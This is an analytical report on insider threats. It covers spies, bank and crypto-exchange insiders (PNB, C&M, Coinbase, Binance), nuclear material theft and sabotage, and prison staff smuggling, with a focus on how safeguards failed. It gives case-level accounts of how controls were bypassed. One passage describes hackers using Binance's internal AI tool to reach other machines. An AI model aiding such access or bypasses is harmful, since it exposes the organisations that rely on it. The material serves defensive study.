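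*Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), by the security news site Zero Day, draws on the statement of offence filed with the former executive's guilty plea. In April 2022 the executive, Williams, contacted a Russian broker under a false name and agreed to sell the broker an exploit for about $240,000. He copied code onto a portable drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney, bypassing the air gap that protected it from hackers on the internet.

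In October 2024 Trenchant learned that a foreign broker had some of its code and opened an inquiry. Williams oversaw the investigator. The inquiry found the network was secure, apart from a former employee's improper use of the internet on an air-gapped device. A few months later Williams told a developer over a video call that the company suspected him of working for someone else, and the company later fired the developer. The developer says he had no access to the exploits he was suspected of stealing. Prosecutors say Williams stood by while another man took the blame for Williams's thefts.

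Williams could not direct the FBI's separate investigation. He still signed a $500,000 contract for one more exploit in June 2025 and delivered it days before a voluntary interview with FBI agents. The agents asked him how someone could have taken the code, and he described the method he had used. In August they confronted him with his contracts and payment records, and he confessed.

According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, Williams sold eight exploit components for up to $4 million, and the company lost $35 million. He told the court he had suffered from depression, burnout and financial pressure. Prosecutors replied that he had earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant over the same period, as Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports. His lawyer said the exploits were unclassified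 commercial products, and prosecutors charged him with stealing trade secrets, not espionage. He had earlier worked for an Australian intelligence agency, reportedly on a team that certified encryption devices and firewalls for classified networks. There is no evidence that he abused that job, but his case shows that someone can pass the vetting for such work and turn dishonest years later.

Nathan Laatsch was an IT specialist in the insider-threat division of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. According to Anderson (2025), in *Spy-catcher saw "stupid" tech errors others made*, he enabled the monitoring of people who used DIA systems, including employees under secret investigation. In March 2025 he emailed a friendly foreign government to offer classified material, saying he objected to the Trump administration's actions.

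To prove who he was, Laatsch attached photographs of two government identity cards with his name and face blacked out. Other details on one card were enough to identify him, according to court records cited in ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*. An undercover FBI agent then wrote to him, posing as a representative of that government. On 1 May Laatsch left a thumb drive in a park for his supposed contact. It held nine documents he had typed up, some marked Top Secret. Cameras at his office filmed him writing notes by hand and hiding them in his socks, which would leave no record of a download or print job. The FBI arrested him on 29 May after a second visit to a drop site. He pleaded guilty in August 2026, and a judge is due to sentence him in January 2027.

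### What exposed them

The table compares the six cases by motive, duration and means of discovery, and gives the part that technical controls played in each.

| Insider | Main motive | Duration | What exposed the insider | Role of technical controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker and his ring | Money | 1967–1985 | His ex-wife told the FBI | None in discovery; telephone taps helped afterwards |
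| Hanssen | Mainly money | 1979–2001, with breaks | A file bought from a former KGB officer | Logs later confirmed his searches |
| Snowden | Conviction | 2012–2013 | Newspapers published the documents and he named himself | None stopped him |
| Teixeira | Status among friends | 2022–2023 | Documents spread on social media | Logs helped to confirm his identity |
| Williams | Money | 2022–2025 | The company's code turned up with a foreign broker | The internal inquiry cleared the network |
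| Laatsch | Political anger | March–May 2025 | His own email and identity-card photographs | Cameras recorded him after the investigation began |

No technical control raised the first alarm in any of these six cases, although logs and cameras provided useful evidence once investigators had a suspect. Famous cases are mostly failures of such controls, because a blocked download or a quiet dismissal does not become a famous spy case. The six cases therefore don't establish that the controls rarely work, but they do show that a determined insider can get past them, sometimes for decades.

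The three who acted mainly for money also lasted the longest. Payment gives a spy a reason to continue, and a secret buyer has a reason to protect the source. Snowden's and Teixeira's documents became public, which alerted the government to the leaks. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and money does not guarantee a long career. Korbein Schultz, an Army intelligence analyst, received 84 months in prison for selling military information to someone he believed had links to the Chinese government, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center. *Army sergeant pleads guilty in plot to sell military secrets to China* (Seck, 2026) describes a newer case, in which Sergeant Jian Zhao faces up to 10 years.

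A somewhat wider comparison also suggests that spies usually need only their ordinary access. Camp and Williams, in *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*, reviewed ten espionage cases from 1941 to 2001, chosen for their lessons rather than as a representative sample. In seven, the spy took information that came with the job. In the other three, the spy tried to gain more access, which was risky because it attracted the attention of colleagues and investigators. Compartments may therefore help even when they do not stop a spy, because a spy who wants more access has to make requests that look odd.

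Colleagues and relatives often see the signs first, but someone has to take them seriously. In one of the ten cases, Navy photographer Glenn Souther spied for the Soviet Union. None of his colleagues reported his odd hours, unexplained money or foreign trips, and investigators discounted his ex-wife's 1982 report of espionage. He went on to work at a Top Secret Navy facility that kept no record of when employees came and went. Investigators interviewed him in 1986 without enough evidence to get a confession. The interview alerted him to their suspicions, and he defected to the Soviet Union.

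## Misusing payment credentials in banks and crypto exchanges

Missing money is easier to notice than a copied document, because a bank can check its accounts and customers complain when their balances fall. But thieves can move money out of reach within minutes, so a bank that discovers a theft the next morning may be too late to recover it.

### How a payment system recognises a genuine instruction

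A bank's computer checks who is logged in and what that person may do, because it cannot detect what the person intends. Credentials such as a password or security card establish the employee's identity, and rules limit the size and type of payment. For larger sums, banks commonly add maker-checker approval, a version of the two-person rule in which one employee (the maker) enters a payment and another (the checker) approves it. The Northern Bank's vault also used a two-person rule.

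Institutions usually verify each other's payment instructions cryptographically. The sender's system uses a secret signing key to add a digital signature to the instruction, and the recipient can check that the signature came from someone with access to that key. On a cryptocurrency network, a valid signature is normally enough to move the coins. Nobody can reverse the transfer, although the companies that issue some tokens can freeze them.

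None of these checks can distinguish a bribed employee from an honest one, because both can send the same instruction. Software can flag unusual amounts, hours or recipients, but insiders often know what a normal payment looks like.

### Punjab National Bank

Most banks send international messages over SWIFT, which does not move money itself but lets the receiving bank trust that a message came from the sender's system. Punjab National Bank (PNB), a large state-owned bank in India, used it to send letters of undertaking, which are promises to repay a foreign lender if PNB's customer does not. *The Punjab National Bank Fraud in India* (Narayan, 2018) explains that a jeweller might ordinarily use one to fund an import of diamonds. PNB's staff were supposed to check that the customer had an approved credit limit or had deposited enough cash, and then record the letter in the bank's ledger. But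 PNB had not connected the ledger to SWIFT, so staff could send a letter without recording it.

According to the bank and prosecutors, Gokulnath Shetty, a deputy manager at a Mumbai branch, exploited this gap for companies controlled by the jeweller Nirav Modi and his uncle Mehul Choksi. Onmanorama's *Lapses at many levels of bank led to huge PNB fraud* (2018) reports that the bank's internal investigation dated the first fake guarantees to March 2011. By 2017 there were 1,214, worth about $3.73 billion, according to the Special CBI Court, Greater Mumbai's *Order Below Exhibit No. 517* (2025). The loss was smaller, about 130 billion rupees ($2 billion), because the companies had repaid many of the earlier loans, apparently with money borrowed on later guarantees. These repayments kept the foreign lenders from complaining. Modi and Choksi deny wrongdoing. The ICC, an international business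 organisation, reports that Shetty admitted issuing the guarantees but denied gaining financially.

Maker-checker approval should have stopped a mid-level employee from doing this alone. Shetty's limit should have been 2.5 million rupees (roughly $40,000), but he somehow had unlimited approval powers. Prosecutors also accused a junior colleague, Manoj Kharat, of issuing guarantees with him. If he did, requiring a second employee would not have stopped them. Oman Observer's *Officials illegally accessed Level-5 SWIFT password, shared with firm* (2018) reports that Shetty told investigators he had obtained a high-level SWIFT password without permission and shared it with Modi's employees and directors. If that is true, the borrowers could authorise their own guarantees.

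The branch could still have caught him simply by comparing each day's SWIFT messages with the ledger by hand. The bank's rules required this check, and its investigators concluded that it would have exposed the fraud at the start. The regional office received only two of the branch's 12 monthly reports in one year but certified compliance anyway. Inspectors visited ten times between 2010 and 2017 and reported nothing adverse. Bank policy limited officers to three years in one office, but Shetty stayed for seven despite three transfer orders.

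The investigators blamed failings by 54 officials, only eight of whom prosecutors had charged by June 2018. They did not say whether the officials responsible for monitoring knew about the fraud. Many may have skipped tedious work, in which case an attacker would not have needed to bribe them.

In August 2016 India's central bank warned banks about a similar fraud at another state-owned bank. It advised them to consider linking SWIFT to their ledgers and requiring a third approval for large transactions. According to Firstpost's account of the charge sheet, a PNB general manager prepared a misleading reply to the central bank that October, stating that SWIFT messages went out only after staff had made the ledger entries. In September 2025 the Mumbai court dropped the case against a former executive director accused of failing to act on the warnings, after the prosecutor conceded that the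 director had taken no part in issuing the guarantees.

Shetty retired in May 2017. The following January, Modi's companies asked the branch for new credit, and Shetty's successor refused. The companies protested that they had received such credit before, but the branch could find no record of it, according to FA Magazine. PNB's first complaint to the police covered $44 million, and its second, two weeks later, covered about $1.8 billion. If the bank had enforced its own staff transfer policy, a new officer might have asked the same questions in 2013.

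### C&M Software

C&M Software connects smaller Brazilian banks and payment firms to the central bank's systems, including Pix, the country's instant payment network. Overnight on 30 June 2025, thieves used C&M's access to send money out of the reserve accounts that several of its clients kept at the central bank. One client, the financial services company BMP, lost 541 million reais (about $100 million). Early estimates put the total loss at about 800 million reais, and some later estimates were higher.

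Within days, São Paulo police arrested João Nazareno Roque, an IT employee at C&M. They said he had confessed that a man who already knew where he worked had approached him outside a bar in March. He allegedly sold his log-in details for 5,000 reais, then accepted another 10,000 to enter commands in the company's system, for a total of about $2,700. C&M said the thieves had used valid credentials and that its own technology had not failed. This may be true in a narrow sense, since the payment system carried out instructions it received through an approved channel.

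According to Brazilian press reports, BMP learned of the theft when someone at another institution called at about 4 a.m. to ask about a transfer of 18 million reais. The accused worked for a supplier, so BMP could have lost the money even if it had vetted its own employees perfectly. One supplier's employee could also expose several institutions at once.

### Coinbase

Insiders at the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase also took bribes, but they could not send payments. Criminals paid customer-support workers outside the United States, some of them employed by a contractor in India, to copy customers' details from the company's internal systems. Coinbase announced the breach in May 2025 and said it affected 69,461 people. The company said the breach began in December 2024, although a later lawsuit alleges that one worker began taking part in September 2024.

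The support workers could see customers' names, addresses, telephone numbers, images of identity documents, account balances and transaction histories. They could see only the last four digits of Social Security numbers and part of each bank account number. They had no access to passwords, log-in codes or private keys, and could not move customers' funds or access Coinbase's own wallets. The criminals therefore had to contact customers, pose as Coinbase staff and persuade them to send their cryptocurrency. Customers who did so approved the payments with their own valid credentials.

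Coinbase's monitoring had caught individual workers looking up data they did not need, and the company had dismissed them. Coinbase recognised these incidents as part of one campaign after the criminals emailed on 11 May to extort $20 million. It refused to pay and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to their arrest and conviction. Monitoring worked better here than in the famous spy cases, although the criminals still obtained the data.

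The company estimated that repaying customers and repairing the damage would cost between $180 million and $400 million. But the limits on the workers' access ruled out the kind of theft that occurred in Brazil, where one employee's log-in exposed whole reserve accounts.

### Comparing the bribe with the loss

The bribe-to-loss ratio compares what an insider received with what the victims lost. Most of the figures below come from allegations. Two rows cover only part of a larger case so that the bribe and the loss relate to the same events.

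| Case | Alleged bribe | Loss | Loss for each unit of bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNB, guarantees for Choksi's companies | 10.8 million rupees | More than 63.4 billion rupees | About 5,900 |
| C&M Software, BMP's loss only | 15,000 reais | 541 million reais | About 36,000 |
| Coinbase, per customer | $200 | $2,600–$5,800 | About 13–29 |

The PNB bribe comes from a separate case against Shetty. NDTV reports that investigators allege he took the money from a firm that arranged guarantees for one of Choksi's companies. Dividing the whole 130-billion-rupee fraud by this bribe would give a ratio of about 12,000, but would wrongly include Modi's share. The table instead uses the loss reported in The News Minute's *Firms owned by Mehul Choksi siphoned off over Rs 6,344 Cr*. Shetty may also have received other payments that investigators never found, which would lower the ratio.

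For Coinbase, the $200 is what one worker allegedly received per photograph of a customer's record, and the loss is the company's estimated cost divided by the number of affected customers. The resulting ratio is very rough because other workers may have charged different prices, but even a large error would leave it far below the other two.

All three cases became news because the losses were large, and nobody has counted the employees who refused similar offers, so we cannot infer from the ratios what a typical employee would accept. The ratios still suggest that higher pay alone is a weak defence where one person can release very large sums. The C&M thieves could have offered Roque a hundred times as much and still have spent less than 0.3% of what BMP lost. An employer probably cannot outbid such thieves, but it can limit the access that any one employee could sell.

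### Binance and the deceived insider

The largest theft of this kind seems to have involved no bribe. On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, an accusation North Korea denies. Binance says that the hackers worked for months to gain control of its engineers' computers and that the engineers did not know they were helping.

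The preparation began in June, when an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets clicked on a search advertisement and downloaded a tampered version of a common programming tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but by then the hackers had learned what work he and his colleagues did.

In September someone posing as a project director approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, describes several rounds of interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive of a company that did not exist. The interviewers asked him to complete a coding test, and he downloaded the files onto his work computer. The files contained malware that his security tools did not detect.

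On 20 October the hackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the machines of two wallet engineers, including the one they had deceived in June. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that on that engineer's new computer they found a credential for installing programs on the company's servers. Nine days later they used the credential from the other wallet engineer's computer to run a malicious script against the service that signs Binance's payments.

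This service controlled hot wallets, which stay connected to the internet so that customers can withdraw money quickly. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) points out that such wallets can pay without a person approving each transaction, and that Binance's own systems signed the hackers' transactions without anyone stealing the exchange's keys.

Large transfers set off an internal alert, but Binance had to devise new procedures to revoke the hackers' authorisations. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first, according to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026). Binance and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance lifts crypto withdrawal freeze as '$6.3bn theft recovery complete'* that the exchange promised to cover customers' losses and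 had lifted its freeze on withdrawals by 27 November.

The instruction reached the signing service with valid authority whether the engineer was corrupt or deceived. Narrower permissions help in both cases, but other defences help mainly in one. Background checks and loyalty tests do little against deception, since an honest engineer can fall for a fake interview. A rule that staff run unfamiliar code on a separate machine would help protect an honest employee, but a corrupt one could ignore it.

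The AI tool was not an insider in the usual sense, but the company had given it access, which the hackers used to reach more machines. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* quotes Ori Segal, the head of a security company, who thinks that this was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. Attackers cannot bribe or coerce a software tool, but they may be able to trick it or give it orders from a stolen account. A tool that connects many employees' computers can also cause common-cause compromise. If Binance had required both wallet engineers to approve new programs from their own computers, the hackers might have been able to supply both approvals.

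A fixed cap on how much the wallets could send per hour might have limited the loss, provided the engineers' credentials could not change it. The rule is simple enough to write as a formal specification, and a machine could check it without judging anyone's honesty. But on a day of heavy withdrawals, the exchange would want someone to be able to raise the cap.

Deceived employees can raise the alarm if they realise what has happened. Segal notes that a fake job interview discourages this, because the employee would have to admit to using a company computer to look for other work. He has no evidence that this delayed any reports at Binance, but he recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish employees who come forward.

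## Theft and sabotage by staff at nuclear sites

A plant that processes uranium powder cannot measure its stock exactly, because some powder sticks to pipes and filters, some leaves with the waste, and the scales are slightly inaccurate. The plant's accounts therefore have to tolerate some missing material, and an insider who knows the limit can steal up to that amount.

Highly enriched uranium (HEU) and plutonium need the most protection because they can fuel a bomb. HEU is at least 20% uranium-235, and weapons-grade material is about 90%. Sites that hold these materials use several layers of protection:

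- Material accounting compares what the plant should have with what staff find when they measure it.
- Seals on containers and doors are meant to reveal whether anyone has opened them since the last inspection.
- Portal monitors at exits detect radiation from material that someone is carrying out.
- Guards control the gates, search people and respond to alarms.
- Access rules limit who can enter vital areas, the parts of a site where sabotage could cause a major release of radioactivity.

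Accounts and seals can reveal a theft after it happens, while guards and portal monitors may stop it. Bunn (2017), in *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan’s Nuclear Facilities and Materials*, notes that no known theft of highly enriched uranium or plutonium triggered a response from the site's armed force before the thief had finished. The thieves worked quietly, so the guards had no attack to repel.

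### Leonid Smirnov and the 3% allowance

In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch research institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kg of 90% enriched uranium. He was a trusted, long-serving employee whose job included weighing and recording the uranium. According to Hobbs and Moran's *Insider Threats* (2015), a handbook of case studies, the laboratory accepted "irretrievable" losses of around 3%.

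The accounting check works roughly like this:

unexplained loss = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

Nobody investigates unless the loss exceeds the allowance. Smirnov told the American documentary series Frontline in 1996 that a careful worker could keep real losses low enough to take about 1% of the material a month. If the laboratory processed 40 kg a month, which is in the range his figures imply, the 3% allowance would be 1.2 kg. If careful work kept the real loss to 800 g, he could take the other 400 g and the total missing would not exceed the allowance.

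Smirnov took 50 to 70 g at a time between May and September, while his colleagues were on smoking breaks. Luch had no two-person rule in his laboratory and no radiation detectors at the exits, and nobody searched his bag. Inflation had destroyed the value of his salary, and he had read a newspaper article about someone stealing 1,200 g of uranium elsewhere. He hoped to make at most $500, enough for a refrigerator, a stove and some repairs to his flat.

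Smirnov had no buyer. In October he took the uranium to Podolsk station, planning to store it in a baggage locker in Moscow, and met some neighbours whom the police suspected of stealing batteries. The police detained them all, and Smirnov told the officers what was in his luggage because he feared they would spill it. Until then Luch had not noticed that anything was missing. A court convicted Smirnov in March 1993 and gave him three years' probation, though he could have received ten years in prison, Frontline reports.

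Camp, in *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, calls the 3% limit unusually high and suggests that plants base their limits on the quantity that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, which might be only a few grams. This makes sense because a percentage limit allows larger thefts at larger plants. But if the limit is smaller than the normal measurement error, it will keep triggering investigations when nothing is missing. Luch's more basic mistake was to let one man handle, weigh and record the same material. If the work had required a second person, Smirnov would have had to find an accomplice or give up.

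A working exit monitor can also catch an insider. In 2009 Alex Maestas, a technician at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, tried to leave his work area with a piece of gold solder contaminated with plutonium. The gold was worth about $2,000. One monitor missed the contamination, but another, which detected more kinds of radiation, set off an alarm. Maestas received a year in prison. Camp and Williams (2020) compared seven nuclear insider cases, including those of Smirnov and Maestas, and found none in which a colleague's report had exposed the insider.

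### Do insiders commit every nuclear theft?

Bunn and Sagan state that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. They think insiders were probably behind the other thefts too, because the material disappeared without anyone noticing. Later papers often repeat the finding, but they draw on mostly the same small set of cases.

*Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS* (Potter and Sokova, 2002) has the best public list from the period when most of these thefts occurred. It lists 18 incidents involving HEU or plutonium and the former Soviet Union. In 12, the origin of the material is unknown or unconfirmed. Of the other six, one involved uranium found in a shipment of beryllium in a Lithuanian bank vault, and another involved about 2 kg of material that vanished from an institute in Sukhumi, Georgia, which staff had abandoned during a civil war.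 The remaining four were completed thefts with a known source and identified suspects, all in Russia between 1992 and 1994.

If Bunn and Sagan are right, insiders took part in all four thefts. But even if insiders took part in only half of all nuclear thefts, there would be a one-in-16 chance that any four would all involve them. These four cases make it likely that insiders take part in a large share of nuclear thefts, but cannot show that the share is close to 100%.

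Bunn and Sagan's argument about unnoticed losses adds some support. An outsider who breaks in will usually leave signs, but an employee who takes a little at a time may leave none. However, war can remove the guards and accountants as well, as Sukhumi shows.

The known thieves may also be less skilled than most. Potter and Sokova describe most of the early ones as amateurs who struggled to find buyers and often dealt with undercover police. A more skilful thief could have sold the material without appearing on any list. Center for Public Integrity (2015) describes three seizures of bomb-grade uranium, which officials believe all came from the Mayak plant in Russia. Police had caught several of the smugglers, but the case remained unresolved.

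Databases differ on how much material thieves have taken. Potter and Sokova report that the IAEA's database recorded 8.73 kg of stolen and recovered HEU and plutonium for 1993–2001, while a Stanford University database recorded more than 40 kg. Zaitseva and Steinhausler counted 25 incidents, of which governments had confirmed only 17 to the IAEA.

The IAEA's newer figures cover many more incidents but add little on this question. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports 4,626 incidents between 1993 and 2025, of which 14% involved nuclear material and 359 were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the total includes 730 thefts and attempted thefts, more than half of them during transport. Most of the lost or stolen items were radioactive sources used in industry, medicine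 or materials testing, so the thefts are weak evidence about who takes bomb material from plants. Governments also report incidents voluntarily, and the intent is undetermined in 1,120 incidents.

The IAEA dates the last seizure of kilogram quantities of potential bomb material to 1994. Potter and Sokova list two later seizures, of 1.7 kg in 1995 and 3.7 kg in 2000, although other Russian agencies had not confirmed the second. Both involved uranium barely enriched enough to count as highly enriched. The long gap since then may reflect better security, but it could also mean that smugglers have become more skilful.

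Insiders appear much less often in terrorist plots than in thefts. In *Enhancing Nuclear and Radiological Security in Polarized Times*, Baweja, Dunning and Rogers (2025) used a database of plots and attacks by violent groups and individuals. Insiders were involved in five of its 69 nuclear or radiological events, or 7%. That low share is compatible with Bunn and Sagan's finding, since the database leaves out purely financial crimes like Smirnov's and includes plans that barely got started.

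Bunn and Sagan's finding also covers only nuclear material, and perhaps the most damaging nuclear theft was of designs. In 1974 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer working for a Dutch contractor, spent 16 days translating secret documents at the Almelo enrichment plant in the Netherlands. His clearance did not cover this work, but his employer needed a translator and ignored the approval procedure. He took original documents home, and a colleague reported him three times for keeping restricted material there. The company eventually promoted him to a job without sensitive access, and the move alerted him to its suspicions. He left for Pakistan in December 1975. Hobbs and Moran report that he used what he had learned to help build Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and later supplied centrifuge technology to Libya, North Korea and Iran.

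### The plot to steal 18.5 kg

In December 1998 the Chelyabinsk branch of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) announced that it had stopped workers at a nuclear site from stealing 18.5 kg of material. Bunn and Sagan cite the case as an insider conspiracy and note that the amount could have been enough for a bomb. An official at Russia's atomic energy ministry told Bunn in a 2000 interview that the material was highly enriched uranium.

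It's uncertain whether the plot was real. Potter and Sokova report that some Russian researchers thought the FSB branch had invented it to impress Moscow, since the announcement came two days before a holiday honouring the security services. Ministry officials privately denied the plot before one of them confirmed it publicly. No reports of a trial or conviction had appeared by 2002, and nobody had named the site. Some US government analysts still found the case convincing. The 18.5 kg in the alleged plot makes up over 40% of all the material in Potter and Sokova's list, even though the workers apparently never removed any of it.

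Camp and Williams describe a better-supported conspiracy at Elektrokhimpribor, another Russian plant, although it involved isotopes rather than bomb material. After the Soviet collapse cut their pay, several employees diverted 5–10% of an isotope solution and diluted the rest to hide the loss. They worked in different parts of the plant, so together they could defeat controls that would have stopped any one of them. Other staff knew and kept quiet because they saw no other way for people to earn money. Investigators caught the group after noticing its members' unexplained wealth.

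Many nuclear security experts nonetheless discount the threat of insiders working together. In a survey that Bunn and Sagan cite, most of the experts considered a single insider a highly credible threat, but none said the same about a group.

### Sabotage at Koeberg, San Onofre and Doel

A saboteur does not need to take anything off the site, so material accounts and exit monitors do not help. The main defences are staff vetting, searches at the entrance and limits on who can be alone near important equipment.

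All of these safeguards failed at Koeberg, a nuclear power station near Cape Town, in 1982. Rodney Wilkinson, who opposed apartheid, had worked there as a labourer and had stolen its plans for the African National Congress (ANC). The ANC persuaded him to return and attack the plant. He was a military deserter, but Koeberg apparently did not vet its staff, and it rehired him as a safety officer.

Wilkinson tested the searches by smuggling in bottles of spirits. A guard caught him at least once and let him off with a warning. He later brought in four mines one at a time, placed them in the plant, including on both reactors, and set them to explode on a Saturday, when few people would be there. Managers had predicted an ANC attack on 16 December, a symbolic date, and the mines went off two days later. The explosions delayed the plant by 18 months. Cost estimates range from $50 million to 500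 million rand, the higher figure then being worth several times the lower. Wilkinson escaped abroad and received an amnesty in 1999. Bunn and Sagan suggest the attack was a message to management, but the ANC's role makes a political motive much more likely.

The evidence from San Onofre, a Californian plant, is thinner. In 2012 staff found engine coolant in the oil system of a backup diesel generator for safety equipment. The coolant would have made the generator break down when it was needed. The operator found evidence of "potential tampering", and Bunn and Sagan call the incident apparent insider sabotage.

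In August 2014, someone opened a locked valve at the Doel-4 reactor in Belgium and drained the turbine's lubricating oil. The turbine overheated, and the reactor was out of service for months. Bunn and Sagan (2018), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage*, put the damage at about $200 million and said that investigators had not found the culprit. A labour dispute is one possible motive.

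The inquiry at Doel also drew attention to Ilyass Boughalab, a contractor who had inspected welds in the plant's vital areas. He had passed a security review in 2009 and left to fight for jihadists in Syria in late 2012. He had no part in the sabotage, which happened almost two years later. His family said he adopted extremist views after the review. If so, even a perfect background check in 2009 would have cleared him.

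None of the three incidents released radiation. Wilkinson deliberately attacked Koeberg before its reactors had fuel, so the lack of a release there was due more to his restraint than to the plant's security. San Onofre was not operating, and damage to Doel's turbine could not have caused a release.

It is unclear how common sabotage is. A study by the US nuclear regulator, cited by Bunn and Sagan, found 32 possibly deliberate acts of damage at 24 reactors and construction sites between 1974 and 1980, and attributed most of them to insiders.

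### Safeguards weakened by routine

Staff can also disable a safeguard without meaning any harm. On a visit to a Russian nuclear institute in the mid-2000s, Bunn saw two portal monitors, one American and one Russian, outside a vault of weapons-grade material. The building next door made medical isotopes, and its Thursday work released enough radiation to set off the American monitor. Staff switched that monitor off on Thursdays and relied on the less sensitive Russian one, a routine that anyone working there would have known and could have used to time a theft.

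False alarms caused a similar problem at Y-12, a Tennessee site that stores enough HEU for thousands of weapons. In 2012 three protesters, including an 82-year-old nun, went through four layers of fences and set off several alarms. Nobody checked until the protesters had spent some time hammering on the wall of the storage building and pouring blood on it. Guards inside heard the hammering and assumed it was construction work. A new detection system was producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras that guards needed to check alarms had been broken for months.

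Staff can also undermine the realistic drills that might have revealed such habits. The US Department of Energy found in 2004 that the company guarding Y-12 had for years told its guards in advance where mock attackers would strike. The company had received $2.2 million in bonuses for its performance in the exercises.

An insider can take advantage of several small lapses at once. One night in 1979 David Dale, a temporary contractor at a General Electric fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, got past the gate with a driving licence that resembled a permanent employee's badge. Another gate had been removed for repairs, and a lock had failed. He took two cans of low-enriched uranium, which cannot fuel a bomb, and demanded $100,000 for their return. The FBI identified him within days, partly from his handwriting.

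The protection a seal gives depends heavily on how people inspect it. Security researcher Roger Johnston reported in 2001 that testers had defeated all 120 types of seal they tried, all in common commercial or government use, without leaving signs that the usual inspections would detect. They took about five minutes on average and used materials from a hardware shop. Some high-tech seals did worse than simple ones when used as they are in the field. An ordinary employee might find this harder than the specialists who ran the tests, and more careful inspections might catch some of the tampering. Still, a seal that looks intact is weak evidence that nobody has opened the container. This is a concern for proposals to protect AI chips with the kind of seals that nuclear inspectors use.

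Tegmark and Omohundro cite the disputed story that the locks on America's Minuteman missiles were set to eight zeros. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command chose this setting because it feared that a real code would delay a wartime launch. He said that this lasted until 1977 and that his crew checklist included making sure the dials were still at zero. The US Air Force told Congress in 2014 that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. Both accounts could be accurate if the zeros meant that the lock was not yet in use, but then the missiles had no working code lock during those years, which was Blair's main complaint.

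## Prison staff who carry contraband and assist escapes

A prison mainly has to check people on their way in, because phones, drugs and tools are worth far more inside than outside, whereas a nuclear plant has to check people on their way out to stop theft. Staff go through the prison's entry check more often than anyone else.

Maryland's state prisons illustrate the usual safeguards. *Special Joint Commission on Public Safety and Security* (Cherry, Eastwood and colleagues, 2013), a report for the state legislature, describes a rule that everyone who enters, including officers and lawyers, must clear a metal detector and a thorough pat-down. The prisons also had 2,840 cameras, dogs to sniff out contraband, and locked doors between zones. At one Baltimore site, a phone-blocking system costing about $2 million a year let calls through only from approved numbers, and prisoners were soon queuing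 for the payphones. The system does not stop drugs, and it creates a reason to bribe anyone who can add a number to the approved list.

Even a properly conducted search can miss contraband. A senior Maryland prison official testified that officers hid contraband in their lunches and that a pat-down will not find anything inside a body cavity, Fox News reports. Searches of staff also depend on colleagues' willingness to do them, and the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that federal prisons had not effectively carried out their 2013 policy on staff searches. Unlike a visitor, an officer who gets a parcel inside can take it straight to a cell, carry it between locked zones or warn a prisoner that a search is coming.

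### Contraband arrests in Georgia

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Hundreds of GA prison employees had a lucrative side hustle* (2023) reports more than 425 arrests of Georgia state prison employees for crimes on the job since 2018, at least 360 of which involved contraband. The state fired another 25 employees over contraband without arresting them. Reporters compiled these figures from incident reports, court papers, staffing records and officers' certification files.

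The arrest count may include people who were never convicted, and it leaves out those who were never caught. One officer admitted that she had been smuggling for 14 months, starting when she was a cadet. She bought tobacco at $40 a can and sold it to prisoners for $500, until staff found the payments on a phone they had seized from a prisoner. Another officer, caught at the entrance with drugs hidden in water bottles, said it was her first attempt, but a phone in her car held records of 35 transactions worth more than $5,000.

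Georgia officials say that prisoners' friends, relatives and gang associates bring in most of the contraband. The arrests cannot show whether this is true, partly because smuggling by outsiders can also involve staff, as when an officer ignores a drone delivery.

Associated Press' *Investigation*, a summary of the newspaper's findings, adds that nearly eight in ten of the arrested employees were women and nearly half of those whose age was known were 30 or younger. This may mostly reflect hiring, since Georgia's typical new officer is a young woman with no law enforcement experience. Without the same figures for the whole workforce, we can't tell whether young women are more likely than their colleagues to smuggle. The newspaper also found at least a dozen cases involving sergeants or higher ranks, and prosecutors charged the warden of Smith State Prison with taking bribes from a smuggling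 ring.

Low pay and understaffing make prison officers easier to recruit as smugglers. Georgia pays its officers less than many other states do, and its prisons are badly short of staff. Applicants need a high school diploma and no felony record, but unlike the federal prison system, the state does not check their finances. A lieutenant with more than 20 years' service told investigators that he had fallen behind on his mortgage despite a $52,000 salary and a second job. He smuggled in drug-soaked paper three times for $2,500 a trip, or about two and a half weeks' salary. Higher pay might have stopped him, but it would do little to counter bribes from the richest prisoners. One had used a smuggled phone to steal $11 million from a film executive's brokerage account, and said he could pay as much as $10,000 for phones.

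Indictments over the ring at Smith described the state as stuck "in a cycle of 'whack a mole'", because new corrupt officers kept replacing the ones it arrested. After an arrest, prisoners still want contraband and still have the money to buy it. The arrest also creates a vacancy that a short-staffed prison has to fill quickly, sometimes with someone a gang has encouraged to apply.

Honest officers may also have been afraid to turn down bribes. Investigators believe that the ring's leader ordered the murder of an officer who was cracking down on contraband, and that the killer shot an 88-year-old man by mistake.

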